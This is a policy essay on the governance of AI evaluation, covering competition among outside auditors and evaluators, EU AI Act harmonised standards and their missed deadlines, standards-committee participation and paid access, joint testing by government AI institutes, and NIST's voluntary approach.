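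The three largest credit rating agencies still account for about 95% of outstanding ratings from recognised agencies, even though the formal barrier to entry fell in 2006. Investors know their rating scales, and many private investment rules name these agencies. But newer agencies have won a substantial share of the business in some complex securities. The best-known is Kroll Bond Rating Agency, which entered the market in 2010. Opening the market late evidently helped some competitors without displacing the leaders.

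The White House accord doesn't yet create this kind of privilege. It names no auditors and gives their reports no special legal value. That could change if Congress codifies the accord and accepts reports only from "recognised" auditors. The history of the rating agencies suggests that Congress should publish the requirements for recognition before it gives those reports legal value.

### Remedies, and who would sell them

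The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators whose members include METR and Transluce, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. A common standard gives evaluators bargaining power. If one evaluator refuses a contract that forbids publication, the developer can hire another, but this is much harder when all the leading evaluators refuse. NTIA had already warned that nondisclosure agreements could limit what outside testers tell the public.

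The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, focuses on how much confidence an audit can justify. Its founder, Miles Brundage, previously led policy research at OpenAI. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest is close to the best current practice, in which auditors have limited access for a limited time. The highest would provide enough evidence to detect deliberate deception by the developer, as a treaty between rival countries might require. A reader who knows the level is less likely to mistake a brief review for a thorough investigation. AVERI does not sell audits, so it has less to gain from recommending them.

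Audit firms have also been quick to propose solutions. Desai recommends minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of audit quality, with accreditation where appropriate. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, calls for rules to protect careful auditors from being undercut. Two days after the accord, the accounting firm EY published an article by Depa, Vanvaria and colleagues (2026) in *From Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligence*. The article argues that companies must now prove that people can trust their AI, and promotes independent assurance as one way to do so.

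These firms know how audits go wrong. Their commercial interest doesn't make them mistaken, but it does affect which remedies they are likely to favour. Suppose accreditation costs an audit firm $200,000 a year. A firm with 100 AI clients could recover this by charging each $2,000, while a specialist with four clients would need $50,000 from each. Desai wants standards to be affordable for small developers, but they need to be affordable for small evaluators too.

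Disclosure would cost little and help readers judge a report, but an auditor that discloses that a client provides half its income may still be afraid to lose that client. Accreditation can remove incompetent auditors, and reviews of audits can catch careless ones, but none of these remedies changes who chooses and pays the auditor. A common fund that assigned auditors would change that, but developers would have to accept it or a government would have to impose it.

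### How settled the market is

The market still looks quite easy to change. Anthropic has named three evaluators and OpenAI has signed four, with METR on both lists, so together they use at most six organisations. But Anthropic is in early discussions with others, and OpenAI calls its agreements a first phase. Four of the accord's six signatories have until the end of December to catch up.

Companies' formal commitments to an auditor are also fairly short. A SOC 2 report usually covers no more than a year, so a company can choose a new auditor for the next one. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates normally last three years, with checks at least annually, but a company can transfer its certificate to another accredited firm before it expires. Switching AIUC-1 auditors should also be simpler than leaving AIUC-1, because the company keeps a standard that its customers already recognise.

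An embedded evaluator is harder to replace because its successor has to learn how the company trains its models, where it keeps the relevant records and whom to ask when something looks wrong. If this takes three months, a company that changes evaluators every year would lose a quarter of its evaluation time, while one that changes every three years would lose a twelfth. The company would therefore have a good practical reason to keep its evaluator, even if the evaluator had become too friendly with its staff. Overlapping contracts would reduce the delay, but the company would have to pay two teams for a while.

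Evaluators may find it harder than developers to end the relationship. If an evaluator worked only for the six signatories and earned the same amount from each, losing one would cut its income by about 17%. A large accounting firm depends less on any one audit fee, but it may have much more consulting work to lose.

Using the same evaluator, METR, could also give Anthropic and OpenAI the same blind spots, as sharing a harness does. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This gives developers a reason to keep trying new evaluators, but also makes it hard to tell which are good.

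## Standards bodies, public institutes and the timing of AI standards

Auditors need a standard to check a company against. The six signatories of the White House accord will write their own internal standards. In the European Union, however, committees are writing standards for AI developers, and a company that follows them will face less regulatory risk.

### How a voluntary standard becomes the safe choice

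The EU's AI Act puts demanding requirements on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It requires them to be suitably accurate and robust, for example, but doesn't say how to test for this. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* traces this design to Europe's product safety rules, under which the law sets the aim and standards supply the technical detail. For AI, the process has four steps:

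1. The European Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on particular requirements.
2. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards, and national standards bodies vote on them.
3. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to each standard in the EU's Official Journal. The text is then a "harmonised" standard.
4. Regulators presume that a system that meets the harmonised standard also meets the legal requirements it covers.

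Following a harmonised standard is voluntary. According to *Standard Setting* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company may instead interpret the law itself, with the help of books, guides or lawyers, but it is then not presumed to comply. Suppose that following the standard costs €100,000 and the company's own, equally good method costs €60,000. If there is a 5% chance that a regulator rejects the company's method, at a cost of €1 million in delays and repeated work, that method costs €110,000 on average. Most companies would choose the standard, even if they thought their own method was just as good.

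A standard can also become hard to avoid even if no law requires it. A large customer can require its suppliers to follow ISO/IEC 42001 through its contracts. World Trade Organization rules encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards, though with broad exceptions. One company can even set a standard alone, as Mueller's history of Netscape's list of certificate authorities shows.

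### The EU's missed deadlines

JTC 21 has existed since June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Most of the later dates come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI by April 2025 |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission extends the deadline to August 2025 |
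| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the new deadline |
| Mid-2026 | The EU amends the AI Act and postpones the high-risk rules |
| October 2026 | The first harmonised standard appears |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules start for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules start for high-risk AI inside products that already have safety laws, such as machinery |

The missing standards were one of the official reasons for postponing the rules, so a company that dislikes the rules may have a reason to prolong the drafting of standards, much as IBM's representatives exploited disputes over OSI. Nobody has shown that this happened with the AI standards, and drafting standards for a new technology is slow even when nobody obstructs it.

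The extra time may not be enough. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that a European standard takes six years on average and that the Commission wants to cut this to four. Six years from May 2023 is May 2029, nine months after the last high-risk rules start. Four years is May 2027, which would leave companies seven months to prepare for the first rules.

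Some critics think the law itself is the problem. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and only bought time. If so, finishing the standards would make the law easier to follow but would not fix its excessive demands.

The only finished standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October. The Commission had not by then requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It points their developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code doesn't bring the same legal presumption.

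### What fifty insiders said

Committees rarely publish who proposed or drafted a standard, so researchers have to ask the people involved. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a University of Oxford study, including people who write standards at the traditional bodies, people at rival groups such as industry consortia, and users of standards in government and business. Standards-makers have a stake in making more standards, and one interviewee said that to some of them "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO". Partly because of that stake, Roberts and Ziosi sought varied opinions instead of a representative sample.

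The interviews focused on fairness in large language models, an especially hard subject for a technical committee. Older fairness standards mostly cover systems that sort people into groups, such as "interview" and "reject". A chatbot writes text, so there may be no single decision to count.

Countries also disagree about what is fair. Under a US rule of thumb, a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most successful group's. If an employer selects 50% of men and 42% of women, the ratio is 84%, so the process passes. But one interviewee said a system built to a standard with this rule would be illegal in Britain. An international committee can avoid the disagreement by keeping its text general, but the text may then be of little help to testers. One ISO/IEC report, for example, treats bias as a kind of inaccuracy.

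The interviewees had three main concerns about how the committees work:

- **Speed.** An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months. A 36-month project that started when ChatGPT came out would have finished in November 2025, by which time evaluators were testing agents. Faster procedures exist, but they involve less scrutiny and so make it easier for a company to get its own text approved.
- **Participation.** ISO and IEC's joint AI committee has 45 participating countries and 25 observers. But richer countries send larger delegations, while poorer ones often abstain. One interviewee compared corporate experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards with charity representatives who struggle to find five.
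- **Expertise.** Standards committees have little experience of ethical disputes, and newcomers take a long time to learn the procedures. One interviewee thought it took over 18 months to become comfortable with them.

Each country has one vote, but a multinational can influence several votes by placing employees on several national committees. Interviewees said that OpenAI and some other leading developers were largely absent from the committees, preferring newer and quicker organisations. Companies therefore have plenty of influence on the committees, but the people who know the latest models best do not always take part.

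Wider participation can also slow the work. Some new members attended irregularly and reopened questions that the others had nearly settled. The IETF slowed in a similar way when it became more commercial, but here the delay came partly from people with less money and time. Training and steady funding might reduce the delay without excluding anyone.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional standards bodies should concentrate on "trailing-edge" matters, meaning well-understood problems and general procedures. They argue that AI institutes and industry consortia should write the detailed "leading-edge" specifications, such as how to test a new model for a particular danger. For example, an ISO standard could require a company to test for bias before release, and the company could use a benchmark from the consortium MLCommons to do so. MLCommons already has formal links to the ISO/IEC committee,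 but the government AI institutes' links appear weak.

This division of labour would let testers replace a method without renegotiating the whole standard. But whoever writes the detailed specification also decides which answers count as harmful and what score is good enough. Handing it to a quicker group leaves these choices to fewer countries and often more developers. The arrangement would be safer if the slower body could reject a specification and had more than one to choose from.

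Roberts and Ziosi also point out that different companies' AI models, unlike railways, rarely need to work together. Most AI standards are instead meant to prevent harm to other people, so a company gains little from adopting one just because its rivals have. The network effect in Arthur's model should therefore be weaker for these standards than for a log format or leaderboard. If an AI safety standard becomes locked in, a law or a buyer's rule will probably be the reason.

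### Calling a benchmark a standard

A test may also gain authority from the way people describe it. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that companies and governments talk about AI evaluations as if they were standards. A formal standard is technical, but it also needs agreement among the affected groups and approval from experts and, often, a recognised body. In most fields, people agree on a standard and then test whether products meet it, but in AI the test often comes first and takes the place of the agreement.

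This would be a problem because whoever writes a test makes choices that are not purely technical, such as whose safety counts, which languages to include and which mistakes matter. People who think of the test as a standard may assume that groups with a wide range of interests debated these choices, and that whoever wrote it is an expert on child safety or elections as well as on AI.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, runs a well-known series of visual-puzzle benchmarks. In a July 2025 statement on US policy, it called benchmarks "both technical tools and diplomatic levers" and warned that China could gain influence by setting "AI measurement standards". In this case Abdu and Jacobs are right, because the statement moves from benchmarks to standards without describing any process for reaching agreement. A small organisation chose the puzzles, and no committee of regulators, users and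 rival developers voted on whether they were the right measure of progress.

It's less clear that calling such tests "standards" has given them much authority. Baack and colleagues found little agreement among developers on which benchmarks to highlight. The ARC statement shows what the foundation hoped benchmarks would achieve, but it isn't evidence that officials mistook its puzzles for an agreed standard.

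Another of Abdu and Jacobs's examples is weaker. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" compared with the testing of aircraft and cars, and asked for more funding for measurement. Abdu and Jacobs interpret this as an argument for delaying regulation, but Amodei said the funding was needed to make testing and auditing effective. His description of the science as immature is also hard to reconcile with presenting its methods as a settled standard.

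Abdu and Jacobs want agreed standards to come before evaluations, with a real role for the public and experts on the harms in question. Requiring this for every test would be too slow, because evaluators would have to wait years to examine a new danger. It would be more practical to agree early on which harms matter and who decides, and leave evaluators free to change the test questions.

### Paying to read the rules

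ISO and the national members of the European standards bodies sell their standards, which makes it harder for people to read the rules and object to them. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice considered this practice in a case brought by two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know.

The two groups had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mainly on the safety of toys. The Commission refused on the grounds that publication would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower court agreed. The Court of Justice overturned the refusal, reasoning that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people have an overriding interest in being able to find out what the law requires of them.

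The ruling concerned access to documents that the Commission held, and it gives people a strong basis for requesting a standard from the Commission. The judges did not decide whether harmonised standards can have copyright, and they did not order the standards bodies to put their catalogues online for free. Their reasoning should apply to EN 18286, which now has the same kind of legal effect as the toy standards.

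The standards bodies argue that sales of standards pay for the work. They need staff to organise meetings, edit and translate drafts, and keep old standards up to date. Without sales, the money would have to come from governments, membership fees or the companies that take part. Higher fees could drive out small organisations, and relying on a few large companies could give those companies more influence. This is a serious argument, although employers usually pay the salaries of the experts who write the text.

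IEC charges 225 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42001, so a set of ten standards at that price would cost 2,250 francs. An AI developer would barely notice the expense, but a student or a small charity that wanted to check the developer's claims might give up. Standards bodies could let everyone read the text for free and still keep some of the income by charging for printed copies, searchable collections and training. The IETF gives its standards away, but the companies that send engineers and sponsor meetings pay many of its costs.

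### Who is in the room

People who can read the final text for free still can't see who wrote it. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about the AI standards. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the group objected that the standards bodies don't have to name the people who draft them and don't publish minutes. It also argued that the Commission had failed to ensure a balance of interests.

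An earlier reply to the group's questions, *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), calls transparency a key principle of standards work. It adds that participants must follow a code of conduct and are reminded of it at the start of every meeting. Even with these rules, outsiders can't check whether employees of one company dominated the discussion unless they know who attended.

Confidentiality may make it easier for participants to compromise, because their employers can't read every concession, and some may want it to avoid harassment. Publishing each participant's employer and how each country voted, but not every remark, would expose an imbalance while protecting frank discussion. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards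 for AI*, 2026). The first standard had already taken effect by then, but most of the others are still drafts.

### Who runs the joint tests

Government AI institutes work faster than standards committees, but they have not had equal control over their joint work. Adan and colleagues examined each institute's role in three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

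Among the other institutes, Australia ran its own tests in both 2025 exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some in the second. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. Canada's limited role suggests that national wealth doesn't fully explain these differences, though Canada may have chosen that role.

How the work was divided may have affected its quality. In the exercise on AI agents, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part, and Kenya's staff could judge the Kiswahili answers but did not control the scoring tools, so they could notice errors but had little power to correct them. Adan and colleagues don't claim that the division of work caused the errors, since AI models generally have less training data in these languages.

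The same study's twelve African projects show a similar pattern. This table covers the eight in which African evaluators took part in testing models:

| Project | Who designed the test | Who controlled the resources | Evaluators' independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbird AI, SAfriSenti | African team | African team | High |
| Lelapa AI | African team | Partly the African team | Partial |
| Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | African team | Outside providers | Partial |
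| Kenya's part in the agent tests | Shared | Outside institutes | Minimal |
| Kenya's part in the multilingual tests | Outside institutes | Outside institutes | None |

Two of the other projects only reviewed existing tests or research. In the last two, foreign teams used African medical scans or published knowledge of herbal remedies.

The resources needed can be inexpensive. SAfriSenti used university hardware and some rented computing, with no outside funding. A Spanish-led study of scans from hospitals in five African countries needed only one consumer graphics card, so the hospitals lacked something other than computing power, such as trained staff or a say in the design. By contrast, IrokoBench's researchers had to apply separately for five short-term sources of computing credit.

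The table depends partly on how Adan and colleagues classified funding. They counted a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource, because the funder can't withdraw it during the project, but counted free credits from a technology company as only partly the evaluator's. This classification is reasonable for a single study, but over ten years an evaluator that depends on one charity may be no more secure than one that depends on one company. None of the twelve projects had a permanent team, its own computing power and funding for several years.

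Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint exercise have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. This would cost more and make the results harder to combine. The arrangement would be easiest to set up while the exercises are new, because each exercise that reuses the leaders' tools gives the other institutes more reason to learn those tools instead of building their own.

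### The American approach, and how to tell whether standards help

The United States relies more on voluntary standards than the EU does. In June 2025, as Abdu and Jacobs recount, the Commerce Department announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre is part of NIST, and much of its work is evaluating models. In September 2025, for example, it published a comparison of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models with American ones. NIST's guidance on automated benchmark tests is also voluntary. Other evaluators can copy these methods without waiting for a committee to agree on them.

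NIST has argued that shared terms should make AI tests easier to compare, and that agreed procedures should help smaller companies that can't afford to develop their own. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report that NIST commissioned, finds that there is no shared method for checking whether standards deliver these benefits. Even outside AI, very little research has tested whether standards achieve their goals, partly because people often treat publishing a standard as the goal.

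Lane proposes that the people developing a standard first write down how they expect it to work, from the meetings and drafts to the final benefit. Researchers should then estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose that outsiders can reproduce 40% of companies' test results before a new record-keeping standard is introduced. A year later, they can reproduce 70% at companies that adopted it and 55% at those that did not. The adopters improved by 30 percentage points, but the other companies improved by 15 without the standard, so 15 points is a better estimate of its effect than 30.

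Even this estimate could be wrong, because companies that volunteer for a standard may be more careful than others and might have improved faster anyway. Non-adopters may also have copied parts of the standard, which would make its effect look too small. Researchers could reduce the first problem by offering free help with the standard to a random half of the companies that want it and comparing the two halves a year later.

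Full evaluations can be expensive, but their cost may be small compared with that of the programme they examine. Lane cites a proposed US programme of shared AI computing and data with a budget of $2.6 billion over six years. A task force recommended spending $5 million a year on outside evaluation of the programme, a little over 1% of its budget. Lane's method has been useful in medicine and the fight against poverty, but nobody has yet applied it to AI standards, and the report does not commit NIST to using it.

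An evaluation also needs measurements from before the standard takes effect, which are easy to forget and cannot be collected later. The EU's delay gives researchers until December 2027 to record how companies test recruitment software and other high-risk systems before the rules apply.

### Fixed procedures and changeable tests

Current AI standards mostly specify procedures and do not prescribe particular tests. A quality management standard such as EN 18286 covers how an organisation runs its work but does not set a benchmark or a passing score. ISO/IEC 42001 takes the same approach, and NIST can revise its guidance at any time. There is therefore little sign yet that formal standards are locking in immature tests. The more immediate danger is that a company could follow every procedure and still choose a test that its product is certain to pass.

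This could change as the remaining European standards appear, because some of the legal requirements, such as accuracy, are hard to check without naming a method. EU legislators expected committees to update standards as the technology improves, but the legal presumption of conformity applies to a particular version, and a new version needs another round of drafting and approval. Suppose a standard names a benchmark that stays useful for two years, and replacing it takes three. If the committee starts work only when the benchmark stops being useful, the official test will be out of date for three years in every five. If it starts on the next version as soon as it publishes the current one, the test will be out of date for one year in every three.

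Adach (2026), writing for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, explains in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the Commission's October 2026 proposal would replace the regulation that governs European standards. According to The Brussels Times, it would set clearer deadlines and clarify when the Commission can use "common specifications" as a back-up for missing standards. It would also allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the traditional bodies, under certain conditions. The effect would depend heavily on those conditions. Wider use could bring in newer tests much sooner, but it could also give legal weight to a test that one consortium wrote without the broad agreement that a European standard normally needs.
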